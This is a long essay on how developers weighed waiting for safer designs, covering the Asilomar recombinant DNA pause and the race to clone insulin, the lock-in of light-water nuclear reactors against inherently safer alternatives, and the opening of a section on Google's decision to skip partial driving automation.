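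Physical containment relied on barriers such as controlled air flow and safety cabinets, which can fail and which depend on people following procedures. Biological containment used bacteria and vectors that could not survive or spread if they got out. It is closer to what chemical engineers call inherently safer design, because an escaped bacterium dies whether or not anyone notices the leak.

For the riskier experiments, however, suitable bacteria did not yet exist. The participants recommended that scientists clone DNA from warm-blooded animals only in bacteria and vectors proven unable to grow well outside the laboratory. Scientists could already do these experiments with existing bacteria, but under the recommendation they would wait for safer ones. Some participants spent their free time at Asilomar in unscheduled workshops on how to make the safer organisms. According to Time's *Making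 a Safer Microbe*, the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed turning the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a mutant that would quickly self-destruct if it escaped, and volunteered to build it.

Curtiss began with K-12, a strain that had lived in laboratories for so long that it could not survive more than 48 hours in the human intestine. He then added defects that made it depend on chemicals supplied by the laboratory. Most bacteria make their own diaminopimelic acid, which they need to build their cell walls. Curtiss's strain could not make it and would find almost none in a human gut. If the strain grew without the acid, its walls would weaken and it would burst. The strain also needed a supply of thymine, one of the building blocks of DNA.

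A chance mutation can sometimes repair a defective gene. Curtiss therefore deleted some genes, which is very hard to reverse, and backed up other defects by adding a second defect. If mutations independently repaired each defect in one cell in a million, they would repair both in only about one in a trillion.

The strain was ready in 1976, the year after Asilomar, and Curtiss numbered it χ1776 for the American bicentennial. Users had to supply the nutrients it lacked and work with cells that broke easily. The fragility also made it easier to break the cells open and recover the DNA, as Curtiss pointed out in his patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*. Another patent, *Process for transducing Escherichia coli K12 χ1776*, covers a method for using viruses to carry DNA into the strain, which suggests that getting genes into χ1776 was not routine.

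NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976. They ranked laboratories by physical containment, from P1, little different from an ordinary laboratory, to P4, comparable to a military germ-warfare facility. They ranked systems of bacteria and vectors by biological containment, from EK1, based on ordinary K-12, to EK3. NIH accepted χ1776 for experiments at the middle level, EK2. The guidelines set a minimum combination of physical and biological containment for each class of experiment, and better biological containment could partly make up for weaker physical containment. Experiments with DNA from primates, including humans, required either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 system or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 system. To qualify as EK3, a system had to pass further tests of how it behaved outside the laboratory.

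For scientists with NIH grants, this made a voluntary delay mandatory. European countries could choose between American and British guidelines, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts, so the strictness of the rules depended partly on where a scientist worked.

### The race to clone insulin

Insulin was a good test of the rules because several strong groups wanted to be first and the product was obviously valuable. The laboratories of William Rutter and Howard Goodman worked together at UCSF, and Walter Gilbert led a group at Harvard. Boyer had founded Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in April 1976. The university groups began with the rat insulin gene, which required less containment than the human one.

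By January 1977 NIH had certified only two plasmids for work with mammalian DNA. Rutter later testified that his colleagues had held back while they waited for a better one. They preferred pBR322, which two researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed to be easier to use and less likely to pass between bacteria. NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved it in mid-January, but scientists could not use it until NIH's director certified it.

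The news reached Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, through a chain of phone calls. He apparently did not know the difference between approval and certification, and he started cloning. On February 4 he learned that pBR322 was still uncertified, but he and his colleagues kept studying the clones they had already made until at least March 3. By then they knew they had the insulin gene. Rutter spoke informally to a senior NIH official, and on March 19 Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. NIH certified a different vector, pMB9, on April 18. Three weeks later Rutter submitted a paper to *Science* describing the cloning of the rat insulin gene in pMB9.

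UCSF therefore gained only about three months by starting in January instead of waiting for NIH to certify pMB9. NIH certified pBR322 itself in July. Rutter and Goodman announced their success in May without mentioning the earlier work, and the public did not learn of it until *Science* ran a story on September 30. The chairman of UCSF's safety committee had first heard rumors of it from a technician. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the UCSF group had worked so fast under the rules when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments.

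Investigations at UCSF and NIH led to no further action. But in 1995 a federal judge hearing a patent dispute between the university and Eli Lilly found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after February 4 and that the published data had come from the pBR322 clones. In 1997 an appeals court reversed his ruling that this conduct made the patent unenforceable. According to Cook-Deegan, neither side disputed that the breach began by accident. He adds that the work posed no real danger, since pBR322 turned out to be safer than the vectors already in use. The case is good evidence that scientists in a close race will break a procedural rule, but weak evidence that they would do something they thought dangerous.

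The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in July 1976 and lifted it early in 1977. The moratorium restricted Gilbert's group at Harvard but not its rivals in San Francisco, though it was probably not the main reason the group fell behind on rat insulin. According to Stern, a graduate student in Gilbert's laboratory was still having trouble with the cloning at the end of 1977, and collaborators had been slow to supply the gene. A more experienced scientist then took over, and within six months the group had bacteria making rat insulin.

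Human insulin required much stricter containment, and in 1978 it sent both university groups abroad:

| Group | Source of the human gene | Where they worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, funded by the company Biogen | Natural | Porton Down, a military research center in England, for one month | Failed because of contaminated material |
| UCSF, funded by Eli Lilly | Natural | A Lilly facility in France, where the rules were slightly looser | Failed, partly because of contaminated material |
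| Genentech | Synthetic | A leased warehouse near San Francisco and the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles | Made human insulin on August 24 |

Genentech needed only minimal precautions because the guidelines did not cover synthetic genes. NIH was concerned that a natural DNA sample might carry unknown fragments of animal or viral genes into the bacteria, but chemists who assemble a gene know exactly what is in it. Yi reports that Boyer chose synthetic genes to avoid the rules and because he did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. Arthur Riggs, a City of Hope scientist who worked on the gene, later recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan."

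When Boyer made that choice, building genes from scratch was not an obvious shortcut. Khorana's artificial gene had taken 24 researchers nine years. Keiichi Itakura, Riggs's colleague, cut the time to weeks. He and Riggs practiced on somatostatin, a simpler human hormone, and by August 1977 the team had bacteria making it, using pBR322, which NIH had certified a month earlier. The guidelines had made synthetic genes worth developing, somewhat as the Montreal Protocol later did for CFC substitutes.

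Genentech gained the most. It signed a contract with Eli Lilly, and US regulators approved the insulin in 1982. Lilly began selling it as Humulin in 1983. Gilbert's group at Harvard lost the most time, because contamination ruined material that it could not replace within its month at Porton Down. Stern thinks the group might otherwise have finished at about the same time as Genentech, though with a method much further from a commercial product. He doesn't think Ullrich, who soon joined Genentech, would have beaten the company even if his experiments in France had worked.

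The groups chose different methods partly because of the rules and partly because they had different goals. University biologists wanted to know how cells regulate genes, and they could learn little about that from a synthetic copy, while Genentech wanted only the product. Patients probably lost little from the delay, because people with diabetes already had insulin from cattle and pigs.

### Why scientists kept to the wait

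The few researchers who had mastered the new techniques knew one another and often depended on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory, for example, was a major source of the enzyme that made splicing easy. A scientist who wanted to break the 1974 pause would probably have needed help from someone who had signed the letter, and could not have published the results without revealing the breach.

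Most of them also depended on public money, which NIH could withdraw, though it rarely had to. The Harvard Medical School biologist Charles Thomas lost his funding for recombinant DNA work for five months after an environmental group found that he had no agreement on file with NIH covering his experiments. Investigators eventually cleared him of breaking the guidelines. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several grants after he broke the guidelines in 1980 by putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. Cook-Deegan found that privately funded researchers mostly followed the guidelines too, although they did not have to. Scientists feared that a breach would destroy public trust and bring worse restrictions. Within a few years, members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

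Scientists would also have been the first to suffer from an accident. After an earlier meeting on tumor viruses in 1973, Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. They all had them, which meant they had been exposed to the virus, if not infected. Nobody reported becoming ill, but the results made it harder to believe that organisms stayed in the laboratory.

The pause was also easy to keep because it covered only two types of experiment, a meeting was scheduled to reconsider it, and commercial rewards were distant. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the meeting's published statement, noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet, though significant ones were expected. Cook-Deegan compares the pause to racing drivers holding their positions under a caution flag, and contrasts this with putting "a permanent governor on the engine." The insulin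 race supports his view, since the only known breach of the guidelines in a laboratory experiment came in 1977, when commercial rewards were close and the remaining obstacle was a signature.

These conditions all occurred together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Berg's experience suggests that agreement among the leading laboratories was important. He also cared about safety in 1971, but he waited alone, and his neighbors cloned DNA first. After they signed the 1974 letter, none of them could overtake him in the deferred experiments without breaking a public promise.

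### Why the rules loosened

Late in 1978, NIH began relaxing the rules for cloning genes from higher organisms. The weakened bacteria were available by then, but NIH acted mainly because ordinary laboratory bacteria seemed much less dangerous than scientists had feared.

Several findings suggested that the risks were lower than biologists had feared. Biologists showed that bacteria exchange genes across species in nature, so some of the combinations they had worried about might not be new. They also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria generally cannot remove. A natural animal gene that ended up in *E. coli* was therefore unlikely to produce a working protein. Tests at the University of Washington showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available.

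Most of the scientists invited to Asilomar were molecular biologists, but Johnson attributes the relaxation of the rules to practical experience and to the growing influence of specialists in infectious disease, containment and risk assessment. According to the National Library of Medicine, Curtiss came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and urged NIH to ease the containment requirements for it. If K-12 was already safe enough, the special strain he had developed from it mattered less.

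Scientists also had an interest in this conclusion. They lobbied hard against legislation, and the cloning of insulin and growth hormone shifted attention from risks to benefits. Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed a stricter and less flexible law if the UCSF breach had become public in the spring of 1977, while it was considering its bills. The rules could loosen partly because the worst news about compliance came late. Still, the man who had built the safer bacterium had less reason than most to say it was unnecessary, and decades of cloning have not produced the feared epidemic.

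### Was the pause an overreaction, or too narrow?

Some scientists thought from the beginning that the hazard was overstated. Thomas, who sat on the committee that developed the NIH guidelines, called the dangers "imaginary" and "totally conjectural". Stanley Falkow, who helped prepare the Asilomar discussions on plasmids, complained that virologists had dominated them and that the strictest prohibitions fell on those working with bacteria. At the 1973 meeting on tumor viruses, Francis Black of Yale had warned that safety precautions would delay progress against cancer, and argued that even five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives saved.

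Thomas turned out to be mostly right about the risk, but waiting was not necessarily a mistake. In 1974 almost nobody had data on what the new molecules would do, as the people asking for the pause acknowledged. Stopping two types of experiment for seven months was a small sacrifice for time to discuss them. The case for the later rules is weaker. Scientists had to cross the Atlantic to clone a human gene because the rules required a P4 laboratory, and certification delayed the use of a safer vector.

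The deaths Black was willing to risk might have included those of people outside the laboratory. Critics on the left asked why scientists should make that choice for everyone. At the opening of Asilomar, the biologist David Baltimore set aside the genetic engineering of people and the military use of gene splicing. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who would control the research, but they did not invite him. Mertz had doubts similar to the critics'. She thought society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for society's benefit, and she left the field of recombinant DNA.

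Defenders of the meeting could reply that its narrow agenda helped participants reach a conclusion. In three and a half days, they could at least estimate how likely a bacterium was to escape, but they could not have settled whether anyone should redesign human beings. The meeting was not secret either, since reporters attended and could publish as soon as it ended. NIH held a public hearing before it issued the 1976 guidelines and later added nonscientists to its advisory committee.

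But people still argued about the wider questions that had been left out. Fredrickson, NIH director during the dispute, describes years of angry argument after Asilomar in town meetings, state legislatures, courts and Congress. In March 1977 protesters disrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum with a sign calling for "public debate before private profit".

The protesters' concern about profit had some basis. At Asilomar, one of Cohen's former collaborators asked him about the patent application, and Cohen refused to discuss it. He later defended the patent partly on safety grounds, saying that Stanford would require companies with a license to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi sees little evidence in the insulin race that anyone effectively regulated the technology through licensing.

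## Nuclear reactors: why the light-water design did not wait for alternatives

Roy Curtiss finished his weakened bacterium about a year after Asilomar, but the several reactor designs that looked safer in theory needed decades of development. Reactor builders already had a working design, the *light-water reactor*, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, and hardly anyone waited for the alternatives. Almost every power reactor running today is a light-water reactor.

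### Heat that continues after shutdown

In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split more atoms. The water in a light-water reactor carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. It also slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split atoms, so the chain reaction stops if the water boils away. In a pressurized-water reactor, the more common type, the water stays liquid above 300°C because it is at about 155 times atmospheric pressure. In a boiling-water reactor, the water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel.

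Stopping the chain reaction does not stop all the heat, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep decaying. A common approximation gives the share of full power that remains t seconds after shutdown, for a reactor that has run for T seconds, as

0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)].

After a year at full power, a reactor's decay heat is about 6% of that power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. A large reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so an hour after shutdown it still produces about 30 megawatts, enough to boil away almost 50 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel overheats and melts. The fuel's metal casing also reacts with steam to make hydrogen, which can explode.

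Most light-water reactors therefore depend on powered pumps in an emergency, according to Nuclear Engineering International. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down as intended. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, and all three cores melted. Chemical engineers would call the pumps and generators safeguards around a hazard that the design leaves in place.

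The main alternatives try to get rid of the heat without pumps:

- **Gas-cooled reactors with coated fuel** use helium as the coolant. The fuel consists of particles about a millimeter across, each a kernel of uranium dioxide inside layers of carbon and silicon carbide, as described in GRS's *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by Germany's reactor safety organization. The layers can hold in radioactive material at up to about 1,600°C, and designers try to keep the core from getting hotter than that.
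- **Molten-salt reactors** dissolve the fuel in a hot liquid salt at low pressure. In many designs, a plug of frozen salt melts if the power fails, and the fuel drains into tanks that cool on their own.
- **Sodium-cooled reactors** use a liquid metal that boils at 882°C, hundreds of degrees above the temperature at which the reactor runs. The coolant therefore needs no high pressure, and natural convection can carry the heat away after a shutdown, as TerraPower (2021), a company developing such a reactor, told the US Senate.

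Coated fuel works this way only if the core is small or produces little heat for its volume. Doubling every dimension of a core multiplies its heat output by eight but the surface it loses heat through by only four. China's HTR-PM, a gas-cooled plant that uses coated fuel, produces about 3.2 megawatts per cubic meter of core. That is roughly a thirtieth as much as a pressurized-water reactor, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*. This low power density makes the reactor easy to cool but expensive for the power it delivers.

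Light-water reactors can also use *passive cooling*, which relies on gravity and convection instead of powered pumps. Westinghouse's AP1000 stores water above the reactor and can cool its core for three days without outside power. A buyer who wanted passive cooling did not necessarily have to give up light water, but passively cooled light-water reactors also took decades to become available.

### From a submarine to a power plant

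The US Navy wanted a submarine that could stay underwater for weeks, and wanted it before the Soviet Union had one. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, chose pressurized water because it allowed a compact reactor and naval engineers already knew how to handle it. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. Rickover also had a sodium-cooled reactor built for a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, but the reactor leaked and the Navy replaced it with a pressurized-water one.

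The civilian program inherited the Navy's light-water design because it was also under time pressure. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration wanted a civilian power plant quickly, while Britain and the Soviet Union were working on their own. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear program, gave the job to Rickover, whose engineers adapted a reactor planned for an aircraft carrier. Their 60-megawatt plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957. One stated aim of federal policy was to keep the United States competitive in atomic technology, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017). A safer reactor that arrived five years later would have served that aim less well.

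The first fully commercial pressurized-water plant, Yankee Rowe, and the first commercial boiling-water plant, Dresden 1, both started up in 1960, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, however, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, and Britain and France were building them. In the United States, industry and government generally expected nuclear power to remain more expensive than coal until the 1970s.

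General Electric and Westinghouse, the two main American manufacturers, did not wait for alternatives to the light-water design. From 1963 they sold complete plants at a fixed price and agreed to cover any overruns. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* calls the plants loss leaders, with losses that General Electric could afford but a utility could not. In December 1963 Jersey Central Power and Light ordered the first, a 650-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey. Its projected lifetime cost was less than 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would have made it competitive with fossil fuel. According to Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains*, some people doubted this figure from the start, and manufacturers later acknowledged shading their prices to open the market.

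The two companies lost heavily on 14 of these plants, by the U.S. Department of Energy's count (others count 13). But the low prices had attracted utilities to the design, and orders soared in 1966 and 1967, when utilities began to buy light-water plants without a fixed price. A utility had little reason to wait for an unproven reactor when a large manufacturer was offering a light-water one and taking most of the financial risk.

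The danger grew as these orders came in. A reactor the size of Shippingport's produces little decay heat, and engineers could expect a strong containment building to hold whatever escaped from the core. Utilities were soon ordering plants more than ten times as large, before anyone had operated one that size. By 1967 the AEC's advisers had recognized that the molten core of a large reactor might break through its containment. Safety now depended much more on emergency cooling working every time. Manufacturers added pumps and backup power instead of changing the design, because a different reactor would have meant starting again.

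### How lock-in works

The economist Robin Cowan made this history a standard example of *technological lock-in*, in which a technology keeps its market because it entered it first, even if a competitor would have been better. He argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light water dominates largely because the Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched.

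Each plant lowers the cost of the next one of the same design. Suppose that every doubling in the number of plants of a given design cuts the cost of a new one by 15%. If the first light-water plant costs 100, the second costs 85, the fourth 72 and the sixteenth 52. Now suppose the first plant of a better design costs 80. If the two designs had started together, the better one would always have been cheaper. But a utility choosing after sixteen light-water plants have been built compares 80 with about 52 and orders light water again, which lowers its price further.

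In this example, the better design would cost less than 52 from its seventh plant onward. The first six buyers would together pay about 62 more than if each plant had cost 52, and that extra amount is less than the price of the first plant alone. The industry would soon recover it, but each utility would rather be the seventh buyer. No agreement like the Montreal Protocol set a common date for utilities to change designs, so none could count on the others to follow. General Electric and Westinghouse had solved the same problem for light water by paying the early buyers' extra costs themselves.

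But actual construction costs stopped falling around 1970, as Korzekwa found, so falling costs cannot explain why light water kept its lead in the United States after that. Experience in running the plants probably mattered more. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, points out in *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better* (2021) that American light-water plants took three decades to go from 50% of their maximum output to 90%. A new design would have to match that 90% while its operators were still learning to run it.

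Fuel is another barrier. Light-water reactors run on uranium that is less than 5% uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Many of the alternatives need 10 to 20%. When Lyman wrote, the only American pilot plant for such fuel was expected to make 900 kilograms a year, while a single small reactor could use several tonnes. Utilities will not order these reactors until they can get fuel, and fuel companies are waiting for reactors to supply before they build factories.

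Other countries' choices give Cowan's argument mixed support. France had its own gas-cooled reactors, but in 1969 it chose pressurized-water reactors under license from Westinghouse. Canada, however, developed a reactor that uses heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and it still uses that design. A government willing to support a separate industry could resist lock-in, at least in its own country.

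The argument is also weaker evidence about safety than about markets. Cowan describes light water as "considered inferior to other technologies", but a design can be inferior because it wastes fuel or costs too much, even if it is no less safe. The French and British gas-cooled reactors of the 1960s used metal-clad fuel, not the coated particles that make later gas-cooled designs attractive. A utility that rejected light water in 1965 could not have bought a proven reactor that cooled itself.

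### Weinberg and the molten-salt program

Alvin Weinberg helped start the development of light-water reactors and later became one of their best-informed critics. In the 1940s he proposed pressurized water reactors for submarines. Later, as director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, he championed molten-salt reactors. Oak Ridge's experimental molten-salt reactor ran from 1965 to 1969 and produced about 8 megawatts of heat, though no electricity. It showed that a liquid-fueled reactor could work, but it also revealed problems, including cracks in the metal that held the salt.

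The AEC canceled the molten-salt program in early 1973 but soon revived it, and the agency that took over the AEC's reactor research in 1975 ended it for good in 1976. The program's direct competitor for funding was the sodium-cooled breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, rather than light water. The AEC was putting most of its money for new reactors into that breeder because it expected uranium to run short. Oak Ridge had also promoted molten salt mainly as a breeder. The program's end is therefore weak evidence that the government knowingly gave up a safer reactor to save time. Weinberg had to leave Oak Ridge in 1973 after clashing with leaders of the federal reactor program over the safety of light-water plants.

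The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 gave Weinberg's concerns a larger audience. In *The Second Nuclear Era* (1985), he and his colleagues argued for inherently safe reactors, in which physics rather than pumps or operators would prevent a meltdown. Part of their reasoning was that a risk tolerable for a small industry might not be tolerable for a large one. If a core melts once in every 10,000 years of reactor operation, 500 reactors would have a meltdown every 20 years on average, and 5,000 would have one every two years.

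One of the group's two leading candidates was a small gas-cooled reactor. The other was PIUS, a Swedish light-water design that was never built. The reactor would have sat in a pool of water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. If the pumps failed, the pool water would have flowed into the core by itself, stopped the chain reaction and carried away the heat.

*Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports that US utility executives, who would have had to buy such reactors, wanted safer and simpler plants and accepted that these would cost more to build, but "rejected all options for radical departures from proven technology". Their caution was reasonable. The gas-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain, Colorado, had so many operating problems that its owner gave it up, and the sodium-cooled Fermi 1 in Michigan had a serious accident. A German pebble-bed plant,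 the THTR-300, closed in 1989 after the equivalent of only 423 days at full power, according to GRS. A reactor that is safe in theory is still a bad investment if it is often out of service, and its early faults can be dangerous in ways that nobody has studied.

### The Soviet choice

In the Soviet Union, the safer route was a reactor that used light water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons. Soviet engineers had such a design, the pressurized-water VVER, but few factories could forge its thick steel vessel. Planners wanted a lot of electricity quickly, so they also built the RBMK, whose fuel sits in nearly 1,700 tubes running through a stack of graphite. Workers could assemble it on site from smaller parts, and its design drew on reactors that already made plutonium for weapons. The first large RBMK began supplying power at Leningrad in 1973.

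An RBMK uses water as its coolant and graphite to slow its neutrons. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it turns to steam, fewer are absorbed, the graphite still slows them, and the power can rise, which makes more steam. Engineers call this a *positive void coefficient*. The Soviet builders also left out a full containment building, which would have been huge and costly because the reactor was so tall. The earliest VVERs lacked full containment too, so the omission reflected Soviet practice as well as the RBMK's shape.

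On April 26, 1986, the operators of Unit 4 at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the coolant pumps until the emergency diesel generators started. The reactor was unstable, its power surged, and explosions tore it open. Lyman calls the positive void coefficient a major reason for the explosion. The reactor also lacked full containment, so there was little to separate the burning core from the open air.

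Soviet planners hurried even though they had no commercial rivals, because they had production targets to meet and a shortage of heavy forgings. State secrecy kept outsiders from questioning the result. Removing commercial rivals is therefore not enough to make a developer wait. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government modified the remaining RBMK reactors, and Russia still runs several of them.

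### Are the alternatives safer?

Lyman doubts that they are. His report compares the main alternatives with light-water reactors and finds little evidence that any would be significantly safer. Each one removes some hazards and introduces others:

| Design | Claimed advantage | Lyman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium-cooled | Low pressure, natural cooling | Sodium burns in air or water; power can rise quickly if it boils |
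| Gas-cooled, coated fuel | Fuel withstands great heat | Fuel leaks faster above 1,600°C; air or water can get into the core |
| Molten salt | Fuel is already liquid, so it cannot melt | Hot, corrosive fuel can destroy the reactor within minutes if cooling stops; it also gives off radioactive gases |

The sharpest dispute is over sodium-cooled reactors. Lyman argues that designers cannot fully eliminate the positive void coefficient, the flaw that contributed to Chernobyl, from commercial-scale versions. In *Arguments against the Versatile Test Reactor undermine America's climate future*, Ted Nordhaus and Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, call the comparison with Chernobyl false for TerraPower's Natrium reactor. They say the physics of the core would shut down the chain reaction long before such an accident.

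In November 2025, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issued a more detailed review, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*. The panel agrees that several effects in Natrium's core combine to reduce its power as it heats up, and finds that the design can reach a safe shutdown without electricity or operator action. These findings favor Nordhaus and Stein. But the calculations depend on how the fuel rods bend as they get hot, and the panel wants TerraPower to show how much margin separates the core from the dangerous kind of feedback. It also asks for more work on sodium fires and on proving that the natural cooling works. Lyman's comparison with Chernobyl therefore looks too strong for Natrium, but the evidence does not yet justify complete confidence in the design.

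In August and September 2023, engineers ran full-scale tests on a gas-cooled plant, the HTR-PM in Shandong province. They cut the power to the cooling equipment of each of its two reactors in turn, while each was producing 200 megawatts of heat. The helium blowers and water pumps stopped, so the steam generators could no longer remove heat. Both reactors cooled down by themselves. Tsinghua University, whose institute ran the tests, called this the first confirmation that commercial-scale inherently safe reactors exist.

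GRS accepts the test results but describes the HTR-PM as a reactor with inherently safe characteristics, not an inherently safe reactor, because of what the tests left out. The control rods dropped into the core as the tests began, so the tests showed that the reactors could shed their decay heat, but not that they could stop a chain reaction without the rods. The operators also kept the helium under pressure to protect the equipment, so the argument that the reactors would be safe if the helium leaked out still rests on calculation, though GRS considers the calculation simple. Neither test involved air or water entering the core, the accidents that worry critics most.

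A Japanese experiment has closed the first of those gaps on a smaller scale. Researchers at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency stopped the cooling of a gas-cooled test reactor at full power without inserting the control rods. The chain reaction died down as the core warmed, and the fuel stayed below 1,600°C. Together with the Chinese tests, this is good evidence that a small gas-cooled reactor can survive a loss of cooling that would destroy many light-water reactors, though it does not settle whether the whole plant is safer.

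One reason an alternative reactor may not be safer overall is that designers can use part of a safety gain to justify a cheaper building. The HTR-PM has no pressure-tight containment, because its coated fuel particles are supposed to hold the radioactive material instead. Natrium also uses several barriers in place of a conventional containment, and its permitted leak rates are higher than those of earlier sodium reactors. Lyman argues that leaving out the strong building could cancel the benefit of the fuel. He is wrong if the particles perform as they did in tests, but if a batch of fuel were badly made, the plant would have less protection than a light-water plant.

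Developers of a safer design can also rush it. In the 1990s, the NRC concluded that it would need data from a prototype before licensing either the sodium-cooled or the gas-cooled reactors then proposed, but nobody built the prototypes. In 2025, it finished its safety evaluation of Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor, nine months ahead of its original schedule. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* blames the rush on political pressure from Congress and the White House. The NRC's advisory panel nevertheless supported the construction permit, leaving its open questions for the operating license.

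### The alternatives in 2026

Several alternative reactors are running or on the way:

| Plant | Design | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HTR-PM, China | Gas-cooled, coated fuel | In commercial operation since December 2023 |
| Beloyarsk 3 and 4, Russia | Sodium-cooled | In commercial operation |
| TMSR-LF1, China | Molten salt, 2 megawatts of heat | Experimental; first chain reaction in October 2023 |
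| Natrium, Wyoming | Sodium-cooled | Under construction since April 2026 |
| Long Mott, Texas | Four gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors with coated fuel | Construction permit issued in November 2026 |

The American projects are later than their sponsors hoped. In 2020 the Department of Energy chose Natrium and the Xe-100 for demonstration plants, offered to pay half the cost and asked for both to be running within seven years. TerraPower now expects Natrium to enter service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*). Bechtel, the lead contractor and TerraPower's partner since 2020, has left the project. TerraPower is seeking a replacement and says the change will not delay construction (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*).

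Long Mott is less certain because the chemical company Dow, which wants the plant's four reactors to supply electricity and high-temperature steam to a factory, has not decided to build them. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), Dow may make a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and the plant could start in the early 2030s. Its construction permit is the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in the United States in nearly 60 years, but the plant would need a separate operating license.

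Dow's interest shows how safety can be worth money to a buyer. The developer expects the Xe-100 to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 meters, compared with 10 miles for a conventional light-water plant, so the reactors could stand beside the factory that uses their steam. In 2021 Lyman reported that industrial users had little interest in such an arrangement. Dow's 2023 agreement with the developer is some evidence against that, though Dow has yet to commit to construction and can still change its mind.

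No utility or government is known to be turning down light-water plants while it waits for one of these designs. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, chose a boiling-water reactor, which is a type of light-water reactor, for its small plant at Clinch River. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation’s First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) announced the construction permit. Waiting for one of the alternatives would mean going without new nuclear power for years. The Department of Energy estimated in 2017 that a first commercial sodium-cooled or gas-cooled plant would take 13 to 15 years, and that further units would follow only after it had operated for five years. It expected molten-salt reactors to need about 20 years more.

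China comes closest to a test of whether a successful alternative displaces light-water reactors, because it has the only commercial pebble-bed plant, the HTR-PM, and a government that can direct the industry. The HTR-PM took about eleven years to build, and its power costs about 20% more than power from China's pressurized-water plants. Its designers hope to close that gap through mass production, but China has not waited for this before building other reactors. Between 2010 and late 2024 it brought 45 reactors of all types into commercial operation, and it had 27 more under construction, most of them pressurized-water reactors. At Xuwei, in Jiangsu province, Chinese planners have approved a plant that will use one gas-cooled reactor and two pressurized-water reactors to supply steam and electricity to chemical factories.

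## Self-driving cars: Google's decision to skip partial automation

Utilities bought light-water reactors because they worked and nobody was selling a proven alternative. Around 2012, Google also had a technology that worked, software that could drive a car on a highway while a person kept watch. But Google dropped its plans to sell that system and spent most of the next decade developing cars that needed no driver.

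Engineers rank driving automation by level. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road constantly and take over when the software makes a mistake. At Level 4, the car drives with no human backup, though only in certain places and conditions. A Level 4 car is much harder to build because it has to handle everything the driver would have caught. A company can sell a Level 2 system with known weaknesses, since the driver is supposed to compensate for them. Level 2 was the riskier route because its safety depends on the driver staying alert while having almost nothing to do.

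### The commuter test

In the fall of 2012 Google's team thought it had finished, according to Astro Teller, who ran the company's research lab (interview reproduced in Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not*). Google lent Lexus cars to employees outside the team for the freeway part of their commute. They drove to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Waymo, as Google's project was renamed in 2016, reports in *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) that these employees had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew they were on camera. John Krafcik later said, as Waymo's chief executive, that the planned product was called Autopilot and that Google would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules (Crider 2020).

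The Google employees who tested the partially automated cars liked them. One woman found that she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. Teller said that the cars performed flawlessly but the people did not. The employees soon stopped watching the road, and one man turned around at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for his laptop. Videos showed others napping, putting on makeup and using their phones, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017).

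The two halves of Teller's remark are connected because drivers have less reason to watch the road as the software improves, which makes them a worse backup. People would have kept watching a system that often failed.

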